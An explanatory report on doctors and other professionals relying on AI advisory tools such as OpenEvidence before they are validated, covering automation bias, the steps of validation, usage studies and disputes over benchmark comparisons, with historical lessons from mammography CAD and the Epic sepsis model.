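# Relying on AI advice before it is validated, in medicine, law and other professions

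## What does it mean to rely on an AI tool before it has been validated?

Professionals in medicine, law and other fields now ask AI systems which dose to give, which treatment to choose or which earlier case supports an argument. An AI advisory tool is software that gives a professional an answer, recommendation or draft but leaves the decision to them. Validation is evidence that the tool performs well enough for a stated task, with its intended users, in the setting where they use it. Many professionals adopt these tools when there is still little such evidence. How much this matters depends on how they use the answers and which part of the evidence is missing.

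Suppose a hospital doctor needs the dose of a heart drug she seldom prescribes. She asks OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. It is a retrieval-augmented tool, meaning a language model that fetches documents, in this case journal articles and guidelines, and then writes an answer citing them. The answer gives a dose and a link to a paper. The dose looks reasonable and the ward is busy, so she orders the drug without opening the link.

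The doctor is invented, but the parts of her story have real counterparts. The library of UMass Chan Medical School lists drug dosing among the tool's uses and advises users to verify what they find. When NBC News asked doctors how often they open the cited sources, most said they do so only after an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your doctor is most likely consulting this free AI chatbot, report says*. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes a more careful emergency physician, who usually reads the referenced papers. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues tested OpenEvidence with their own queries, without involving patients, and received a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. When they asked about miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular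 AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes both results. A library group's note on the same paper, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), says earlier research had largely overlooked faulty summaries of sources. Because a summary can misreport the paper it cites, a link to a real paper is weak assurance that the answer is correct.

### Use, trust and reliance

The doctor used the tool when she typed her question. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), whose terms later researchers adopted, defined use as the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. For a chatbot, that means consulting it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a tool's output settle or change a decision without fully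 checking it. The doctor relied on OpenEvidence when she placed the order without reading the paper.

Lee and See pointed out that workload, effort and self-confidence, as well as trust, affect whether people rely on a tool. A doctor who distrusts a chatbot may still rely on it at two in the morning because she has no time for anything better, and a colleague who trusts it may read every paper it cites because the hospital requires it. A survey of how much doctors trust a tool is therefore poor evidence of what they do with its answers.

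Reliance also comes in degrees. Researchers on advice-taking express the degree as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

If a doctor first thinks of 10 mg, the tool recommends 20 mg and she orders 15 mg, she has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. If she orders 20 mg, the weight is 1. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which general practitioners who received AI assessments of cancer risk moved about 54%. But the formula needs a first judgement, and a doctor who asks the tool because she doesn't know the dose has no real one to give. Her lack of knowledge also makes it less effective to check only surprising answers, because she will catch errors that conflict with what she already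 knows but miss those she doesn't know enough to find surprising.

Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They called trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They added that trust can be more or less specific, so a person might trust one function of a system and doubt another. Judging whether trust is calibrated requires knowing the system's capabilities, which people learn through validation. Daily experience is a weak substitute in medicine, because a patient who dies after a wrong dose may seem to have died of the disease.

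### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) adopted both terms in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Both problems have a long history outside AI, and Lee and See open with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The two problems are worth considering together because a campaign against over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance.

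Relying on an AI tool is not in itself a mistake. If the dose had been right, the doctor would have saved a few minutes without harming anyone. But she had no way to tell whether it was right.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for what designers and managers do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. A hospital comes close to this if it installs a chatbot and leaves its doctors to catch the errors without knowing how many errors it makes or how many a tired doctor catches.

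An error of commission is doing something wrong, which for a professional typically means following wrong advice, as when a doctor orders an excessive dose that the tool recommended. An error of omission is failing to do something needed, typically because the tool did not raise it. For example, the tool might give a dose that is right for most patients but not mention kidney function, and the doctor might not think to check it. Reading the cited paper may well expose the first error, but it will expose the second only if the paper discusses kidneys.

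Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information or one's own correct judgement, and it can lead to either kind of error. The study by Rosbach and colleagues caught it in a form that is easy to count. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The experts did better overall with the AI. In about 7% of cases, however, an expert who had been right alone gave up the right answer for the AI's wrong one. (A related pair of ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, separates the gains from such switching from the losses.)

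Expertise does not remove automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found the bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a slightly more hopeful picture. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. Making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract some of the mental shortcuts behind the bias. The two positions are compatible if changing how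 the work is done helps but telling people to be careful does not. In that case, the standard advice to verify every answer is sound but cannot replace evidence about the tool.

### The steps of validation

Evidence about an advisory tool comes in roughly five steps, each of which brings in something that the previous one left out.

The first evidence for most tools is their accuracy on test questions. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that a new OpenEvidence model had answered every question correctly on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge. (The Wisconsin queries predate that model, so this result does not contradict the Wisconsin findings.) Such a score shows that a model can answer well-posed questions that have a right answer, but it does not guarantee a good score on harder ones. Boing Boing's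 *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relays an NBC report that OpenEvidence, which had a perfect result on the US medical licensing examination, answered fewer than 45% of a tougher set of questions correctly. That study is unpublished, so the exact figure deserves caution. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmarks in general stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top, and that their conditions differ from real use.

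OpenEvidence itself has made much the same complaint. In June 2026 a comparison in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool on several medical benchmarks. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company replied that such benchmarks were "clearly ill-equipped to judge clinical decision support tools" and alleged a conflict of interest and carelessness about data contamination. Contamination means test questions have leaked into a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. The first stage of the comparison used 500 MedQA questions, according to the abstract that UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* reproduces. If the company's objection to such benchmarks is right, even a perfect score on MedQA cannot settle which tool helps doctors.

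The next step is external validation, which means testing the tool on data from places or periods not used to build it. For a tool that predicts illness from hospital records, this means another hospital's patients. For a language model, it means new questions, preferably ones that clinicians really ask. Success shows that performance carries over to new material of that kind, but only for the tool and task tested. For example, one benchmark found that ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies, recommending less urgent care than was needed. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) later examined whether a tool for physicians fails in the same way and found that it leaned towards caution.

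So far no professional has touched the answer. A study of professionals working with the tool brings one in, and the arithmetic changes. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *a* the share of its wrong answers that doctors accept, and *r* the share of its right answers that they discard for a wrong one of their own. If doctors who reject a wrong answer then decide correctly, the share of wrong decisions is

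*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

If *r* is zero, a tool that errs in 10% of cases, used by doctors who catch half of its errors, leads to wrong decisions in 5% of cases. If a better tool errs in only 6% of cases, but doctors are so impressed by it that they catch only one error in ten, 5.4% of decisions are wrong. These numbers are made up, but research on automation bias describes the same mechanism, and no test of the software alone can detect it. Conversely, a tool with a mediocre score may do good if doctors treat it as a reminder and check the rest.

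Studies of this kind mostly use written cases or stored images, so nobody is harmed and the participants know they are being watched. A prospective trial follows professionals doing real work, ideally assigning them at random to work with or without the tool, and records what happens to their patients or clients. This matters because better decisions may not improve patients' health. The treatment may not work, or the doctor might have reached the same decision a day later without harm to the patient. A trial can establish benefit or harm in the places that took part, with the version they used. It will usually be too small to detect rare but serious harms, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

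Monitoring after release can detect rare harms and declining performance, and it is the only method that keeps pace with new versions. However, it lacks a comparison group and depends on people noticing and reporting errors. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can yet judge well how effective current AI risk management is, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. They also describe field-testing, which evaluates a system in its real operating environment, as a complement to tests of the model.

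### How much evidence a task needs

Not every use calls for all five steps. The steps a professional should want to see depend on the task, the harm an error can do, and how easily someone can check the answer before acting.

When a doctor asks a chatbot for a drug dose, an error can cause grave harm quickly, but for many drugs the doctor can check the answer against the range on the official label in a minute. Validating this use would require accuracy tests for each drug, including in patients with failing kidneys or interacting medicines, and a study of whether doctors actually check the label. They may not, since the annotation experiment suggests that even a little extra effort puts people off. Other doses can't be looked up on a label, and experts differ on them. *Don’t stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint, tested GPT-5-chat on 20 cases of low blood potassium, with questions about the dose,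 the route and the frequency of blood tests. Average accuracy was 45%, rising to 65% when the researchers supplied a dosing guideline, and the model expressed high confidence in every response. The 54 clinicians who reviewed the cases agreed, at least somewhat, with the guideline's recommendation in only two thirds of them.

Advice on treatment is usually hard to check, and doctors often search for it. Anupam Jena, a Massachusetts General Hospital internist who is studying doctors' queries to OpenEvidence, puts clinical decisions at about 60% of searches, Boing Boing reports. A doctor can open the cited paper and confirm that the treatment worked for the patients in it, but that doesn't establish whether her own patient resembles them, which is where the answer on miscarriage went wrong. She may not learn for months whether the choice was a good one, and even then she won't see how the alternative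 would have turned out. The case for a trial that measures patient outcomes is strong here because neither the doctor nor the developer has an easier way to find out whether the advice is good.

A lawyer who asks an AI tool for a case to support an argument is better placed to check the answer. The lawyer can check in a minute whether the case exists by searching a legal database, then read the judgment to see whether it supports the argument and search again to see whether a later court has overruled it. A mistake can seriously harm a client, but the lawyer can make all of these checks before filing anything. A firm would want to know how often the tool invents or misdescribes cases and how many of those errors its lawyers miss. It hardly needs a randomized trial of client outcomes to find that out, though it might need one for advice on whether to settle, which is much more like the treatment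 choice than like finding a case.

Validation is therefore a matter of degree. There can be good evidence for using a tool in triage and none for using it in dosing, or good evidence when specialists use it and none when students do. A new model also reopens some questions that tests of the old one had settled. The doctor with the heart drug had some evidence to go on, since OpenEvidence had plenty of examination results, but she lacked evidence about doses and about how often doctors as busy as she was catch a wrong one.

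## How far has doctors' use of AI run ahead of the evidence?

The number of American clinicians using the AI platform OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues reported these figures in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, using the platform's own logs of 271 million queries from 952,008 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the study as the first of its size on AI in patient care. Over the period, the average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to 39.5. By 2026, about 90% of one month's users came back the next month, up from roughly 70% in early 2024, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

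OpenEvidence supplied the data, with identifying details removed, and three of the paper's authors are its employees. The work had federal funding and none from the company. *JAMA*'s publisher also signed a multi-year content deal with OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. These ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for an evaluation of the answers, which the paper does not offer. Still, the company benefits from high counts, and there is no second set of logs to check them against.

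OpenEvidence claims to reach 65% of US physicians, and Mint put the number at roughly 650,000 in the spring of 2026. Patel and colleagues found fewer, with 556,200 physicians in the logs for the whole period from January 2024 to June 2026. If 650,000 doctors are 65% of the profession, 556,200 are about 56%, and the number active in any one month must be smaller still. Physicians made up 58% of all users over the period. If their share was the same in June 2026, about 410,000 of them were active that month, or roughly four in ten US physicians. That is still a lot of doctors, but it is hard to reconcile with the announcement by OpenEvidence (2026) in March that a majority of practising physicians used the platform daily. The company and the researchers may define a user differently, and Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) rightly treats the 65% as a company statement and not an independent measurement.

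### What the doctors ask

The researchers had a language model sort 38.8 million of the queries by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of physicians' queries, somewhat below Jena's earlier estimate of 60%. Treatment and management alone accounted for 33.1%, compared with 13.9% for diagnosis. According to an Arabic news report, عرب 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), treatment here covers choosing a drug, adjusting its dose, reviewing its safety and handling complications. Physicians submitted 172.1 million queries in total, so if the sorted sample is typical, they asked about 57 million questions about treatment in two and a half years. The percentages depend on how well the model sorted the queries. They also measure use rather than reliance, because they don't show how often doctors acted on the answers.

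Most published evaluations of AI tools for doctors concern diagnosis or examination questions, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*, so the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or a dose remains largely unknown. The question from the doctor with the heart drug was typical, yet it was the kind for which the tools have the least evidence behind them.

Doctors also often ask about fields other than their own. The share ran from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70% and anaesthetists at 73%. The emergency figure may overstate how often those doctors are on unfamiliar ground, because they routinely treat heart attacks and overdoses, and a question about either may well count as cardiology or toxicology. For an anaesthetist, a question outside anaesthesia is a better sign of unfamiliar ground. TechTarget reports that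 doctors mostly looked for studies and guidelines within their own fields, while outside them they wanted information about diseases and drugs. Checking only the surprising answers protects doctors least when they ask about other fields.

Heavy users tend to be junior. Clinicians with fewer than ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month, while those with twenty or more asked 29.9. Physicians within a decade of graduation submitted 61.8% of physicians' queries, and doctors still in specialist training submitted 27.2%. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants each asked more questions, on average, than physicians did. In an editorial published with the paper, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross asked whether ready-made summaries strengthen young doctors' learning or spare them the effort that develops clinical reasoning, a question nobody can yet answer.

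### What doctors told the American Medical Association

The logs of one platform leave out doctors who use something else or nothing at all. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The headline figure in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is 81%, which the executive summary describes as the share who currently use AI in their work. The detailed results define it more loosely, as "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% who had brought at least one use of AI into their practice with the 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered, so it may include doctors who have never used an AI tool. The 81% figure has still been cited as the share who use AI, for example by Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

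The better figure for use is therefore 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. A little of the latest rise may come from the questionnaire, which listed 17 possible uses in 2026, up from 15. The survey was also voluntary, and doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. But these factors can't explain the rise in the share of respondents who use AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, which went from 13% to 39% in about a year and became the most common use. OpenEvidence provides such summaries, though the question covered any product.

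The AMA also asked what would help doctors adopt AI tools. Eighty-eight per cent rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time, while only 44% thought it important that other physicians they know use the tool. Because the question was about what would make adoption easier, a doctor could want validation and still use the tool in the meantime. She may also assume that her hospital has checked it, or use AI only to draft billing codes, where she sees less need for a trial. The 88% therefore does not quite show that the 72% who use AI are ignoring their own standards. A smaller group of 422 respondents said what evidence they look for when deciding whether to use an AI tool, with two choices each. Half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40% picked US clinical trials of the tool's efficacy.

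### Eleven early studies

The peer-reviewed literature on OpenEvidence includes a systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which covers eleven evaluations found in a search of four databases up to January 2026. In three of them, OpenEvidence was only a comparator for another system. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline answers, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Exame reports that the studies had small samples and differing methods, and that the review was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. The oldest studies date from 2024, and the company has kept updating the product since.

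According to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a Mayo Clinic study praised OpenEvidence's accuracy on five cases, and the Mayo Clinic is an investor in the company. Even apart from the investment, a perfect result on five cases would rule out very little, because a tool that gets one case in three wrong would still answer five in a row correctly about 13% of the time.

The reviewers also found that the platform often reinforced clinical decisions rather than changing them. This is mostly harmless when the doctor's plan was sound, since she only spends a minute and gains some confidence. But if the plan was wrong, the tool's output may remove the doubt that would have led her to ask a colleague. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record the doctor's plan before she uses the tool and establish independently whether it was right.

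According to the review, OpenEvidence avoids fabricated references, a well-known fault of chatbots, and a check of 4,979 of its citations confirmed none as invented. That check did not test whether the cited papers supported the claims attached to them, however, and the review describes errors of interpretation despite accurate citations, much like the answer on miscarriage that the Wisconsin pharmacists received.

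In July 2026 OpenEvidence added a feature called EvidenceGrade, which rates the papers cited in an answer from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, down to D, for evidence such as animal studies. It builds on GRADE, a framework that the World Health Organization and many guideline writers use. Doctors had asked for this, and it should help them discount a confidently worded answer that is based on animal studies. A high grade means that the cited paper is strong, but the answer may still misreport it.

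### Two comparisons with opposite winners

Two larger studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models in the summer of 2026, and they disagreed. The first came from Eric Oermann's group at NYU Langone Health. An early version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used 1,000 public test items, half from MedQA and half from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with criteria for scoring the replies. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot version of a reference work that doctors have long consulted. The version published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 repeated the comparison with newer general-purpose models and reached the same result.

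The public items had two weaknesses. They may have been contaminated, a concern the journal's peer reviewers raised, and a panel of three AI models graded the answers. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, as saying that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance". Bonis has an obvious interest, but his worry is reasonable.

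To address the reviewers' objection, the NYU group added 100 questions that its hospital's physicians had put to an internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians graded the answers, three to each, for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had produced them. The general models again scored highest, and OpenEvidence tied with the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Since nobody had published these questions, memorized answers cannot explain the result. Two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak this was the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi cautioned, however, that an overall rating favours general models because they write more fluently and conversationally, and a doctor may prefer a well-written answer to a better one.

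OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system in order to build a competing product, and that the paper came after the company refused. Oermann replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and his institution require. If the allegation is true, it is a reason to scrutinize how the researchers chose their 100 questions, but it does not explain why physicians who could not see the tools' names preferred the other answers. The critics have a better case on the choice of questions, because the group released its grading rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, OpenEvidence cited this as one reason for calling the data contaminated. That is an odd use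 of the word, since a model is least likely to have memorized unpublished questions. But outsiders cannot check the selection or repeat the test, as UpToDate's owner complained. The owner also objected that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. In September, *Nature Medicine* published a letter that questioned how widely the conclusions apply.

The second comparison began three days after the first appeared, when OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco. Less than two weeks later, the group posted a preprint, Real-POCQi, which no journal had yet reviewed. It used more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users, which the company provided. Physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and how easily a reader could verify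 the answer. No author is affiliated with the company, according to their disclosure, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who did the blinded rating.

A company that supplies a study's questions and pays its graders has more ways to influence the result than a rival who only wants it to do badly. Still, neither the preprint nor the NYU paper is necessarily wrong. Feng attributed their disagreement partly to the choice of questions and the design of the scoring. The NYU physicians tended to write short questions, while those in the preprint were far longer. Each study took its questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Two of the preprint's measures also concern sources, which OpenEvidence is designed to provide. Giving both sets of questions to all the systems and having one panel grade every answer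 would test whether these differences explain the disagreement, but neither group did so. Blinding may also have been imperfect in both studies, because a physician who uses OpenEvidence every day might recognize the layout of its answers even with the name removed.

Outsiders have found it hard to do better. The makers of general models sell access that lets a researcher run hundreds of questions automatically, and clinical AI companies typically do not. Oermann's group had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand. After the dispute Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, said that he would grant access case by case, on condition that the company could be "very vocal" about how researchers should run the test. He would exclude multiple-choice benchmarks and any test whose answers some models have memorized. Some of this is sound advice about method, but it also gives the company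 a say in who evaluates it and how. (Four clinical tools, OpenEvidence among them, did open up for NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful errors on which they did better than general models.)

### What none of these studies measured

Both comparisons graded written answers that no doctor had to act on and that led to no patient's treatment. The grades are related to the tool's error rate, but the graders could not observe how many of its errors doctors accept. A ranking also gives only partial information about the error rate itself. A hospital cannot learn how often either system would recommend a dangerous dose from the fact that physicians preferred one system's answers to the other's.

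Ghassemi says there is "insufficient evidence to claim" that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence regularly, thinks this may be the wrong standard, because he regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials and does not believe anyone expects those to affect outcomes. The comparison holds for simple look-ups, which is how Rodman says he uses the tool; he takes tricky cases to a general model. It is weaker for the other uses recorded in the *JAMA* logs. A mistake in a textbook can be found once and corrected for every reader, but OpenEvidence writes a new answer to each question, so the doctor who asked may be the only person who ever sees a mistake in it.

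Nadler argues instead that doctors can judge the tool for themselves. The company sees doctors begin with questions they can already answer, use the replies to decide how far to trust the tool, and then branch out. This is a plausible account of how people come to trust something, but the company's own data reveal a flaw in it as a method of validation. A surgeon tests the tool on surgery, where she can tell whether its answers are right, but then uses it mostly on subjects where she can't. Her experience would carry over if the tool were equally good in every field, but the systematic review found that its performance varied from one clinical field to another.

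OpenEvidence and its critics agree that better evidence is needed. Nadler told Palmer that he would welcome studies comparing hospital readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths between health systems that happen to have adopted different tools. Several researchers named a trial in Kenya, run by the clinic company Penda Health with OpenAI, as a model of outcomes research, though it tested another tool. *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice*, a registered Cambridge Health Alliance study under way near Boston, is an intermediate step. It examines whether the decisions clinicians make with OpenEvidence are safe and appropriate. The participants are doctors in training, and the investigators found that offering access to the tool helped recruit them, since Cambridge Health Alliance otherwise blocks it.

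### Scribes and authorized devices

AI scribes, which transcribe a patient's visit and draft the note for the doctor to approve, came before advice tools. An article in the Miami Herald describes them as the first wave of AI in medicine. Doctors also began using scribes before the randomized trials, which date from 2025 and 2026. In 2024, 21% of the AMA's respondents used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes, a category somewhat wider than scribes. By early 2026 the share had reached 28%, and 61% of respondents who thought this use relevant to their practice expected to have it in place by the end of the year.

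The gap between use and evidence was shorter for AI scribes than for advice tools. It was probably also less dangerous, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers. But she is more likely to catch a wrong statement than a missing one. If the draft leaves out a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, she may not notice, and the next doctor will read a note that seems complete. A trial can use computer records to measure the time a scribe saves, but to count omissions somebody has to compare notes with recordings. Some scribes are also starting to do more than write notes. Abridge, a large maker of scribes, is adding features that support clinical decisions, and a trial showing that its notes save time would not be evidence that its advice is good.

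The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines software that it authorizes as a medical device, such as programs that flag suspicious areas on a scan, before it is sold. But a manufacturer can often get authorization without a new study in patients, by showing that the product is equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA does not regulate OpenEvidence and its rivals, so they have not had even that examination. In the AMA survey, 17% of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, the kind of work for which a maker might need authorization. More than twice as many used it to summarize research and standards of care.

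## What happened when medicine adopted earlier software before testing it?

Even before chatbots, American doctors adopted software ahead of the evidence. Around 2000, radiologists began using programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms. In the late 2010s, hospitals started using a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Independent researchers eventually measured how both performed in ordinary practice.

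### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a mammogram and marks places that might be cancer. The radiologist should read the image unaided, then look at the marks before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The idea was sensible, because radiologists overlook some cancers that they can see in hindsight.

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. By 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Medicare's payments gave clinics a reason to buy CAD whether or not it found more cancers.

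Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists read a prepared set of old images with and without the software. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. Thirty-one were mammograms that had been passed as normal, from women later found to have cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of these readings, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases, up from 16.9%.

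In this test, CAD led to 58 more correct detections and 118 more false recalls, or about two false recalls for each extra cancer. But a quarter of the test cases had cancer, compared with roughly 5 in 1,000 women in real screening. If the same percentage changes applied to 2,000 ordinary women, CAD would find one more cancer and recall 140 more healthy women. The percentages would not be exactly the same in real screening, since the test cases were unusually hard, but a test set with so many cancers still greatly understates the number of false recalls for each extra cancer found.

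Radiologists may also behave differently in daily work than in a test. In the 2003 study, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cancer-free cases. A radiologist who sees marks like these all day learns to dismiss them, and may dismiss a correct one. The absence of a mark gave little reassurance either, because CAD marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases. The gains could be small even on a favourable set of images. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, specialists read 100 cases, 30 of them malignant, and CAD raised their sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) only from 81.1% to 84.3%.

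Nine years after the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) reported a large comparison from ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. In the table, specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom radiologists correctly cleared, and the false recalls are calculated from it.

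| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| False recalls per 1,000 cancer-free women | 98 | 128 | 86 | 84 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The seven facilities in the 2007 study recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 after they adopted CAD, and their biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. The extra recalls and biopsies may have happened because the radiologists were new to CAD and had not yet learned which marks to ignore. Some radiology researchers remained optimistic. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD would become increasingly important if designers paid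 attention to some neglected problems. But a further study in 2011 again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, and the tumours found were no smaller or at an earlier stage.

The objection about inexperience was partly right, because the extra recalls had disappeared by the time of the 2015 study, but the study still found no benefit from CAD. Because clinics with CAD might have differed from those without it in ways the researchers could not adjust for, Lehman and colleagues also compared how the same radiologists performed with and without CAD. The radiologists' sensitivity was significantly lower with it. One plausible explanation is automation bias, in which radiologists pass too quickly over areas the software has left unmarked.

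Medicare later folded its payment for CAD into the general fee for a mammogram. This ended the extra fee but did not require anyone to stop using the software. As late as 2019, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker noted in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many studies had investigated CAD's accuracy but had largely overlooked its implementation.

### The Epic sepsis model

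More than half of American hospitals and health systems keep their records in software from Epic Systems. The company's sepsis model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released it in 2018.

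Hospitals had good reasons to want a sepsis model, because early treatment of sepsis saves lives and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis care. Epic did not charge for its model. It had also launched an "honor roll" in 2017 that rewarded hospitals for adopting predictive algorithms and making other upgrades. The news outlet STAT found that health systems had received up to $1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's.

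The evidence available to these hospitals came from Epic, whose information sheet for the model gave an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

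Scaled down to 1,000 admissions, the results look like this:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Patients without an alert had a 95% chance of being free of sepsis, according to Habib's (2021) editorial on the study, but 93% of all patients were free of it. Doctors were already treating most of the 22 patients per 1,000 admissions whose sepsis the model caught. Only about 5 of the 22 had not received antibiotics in time. If these are the patients an alert can help, staff had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

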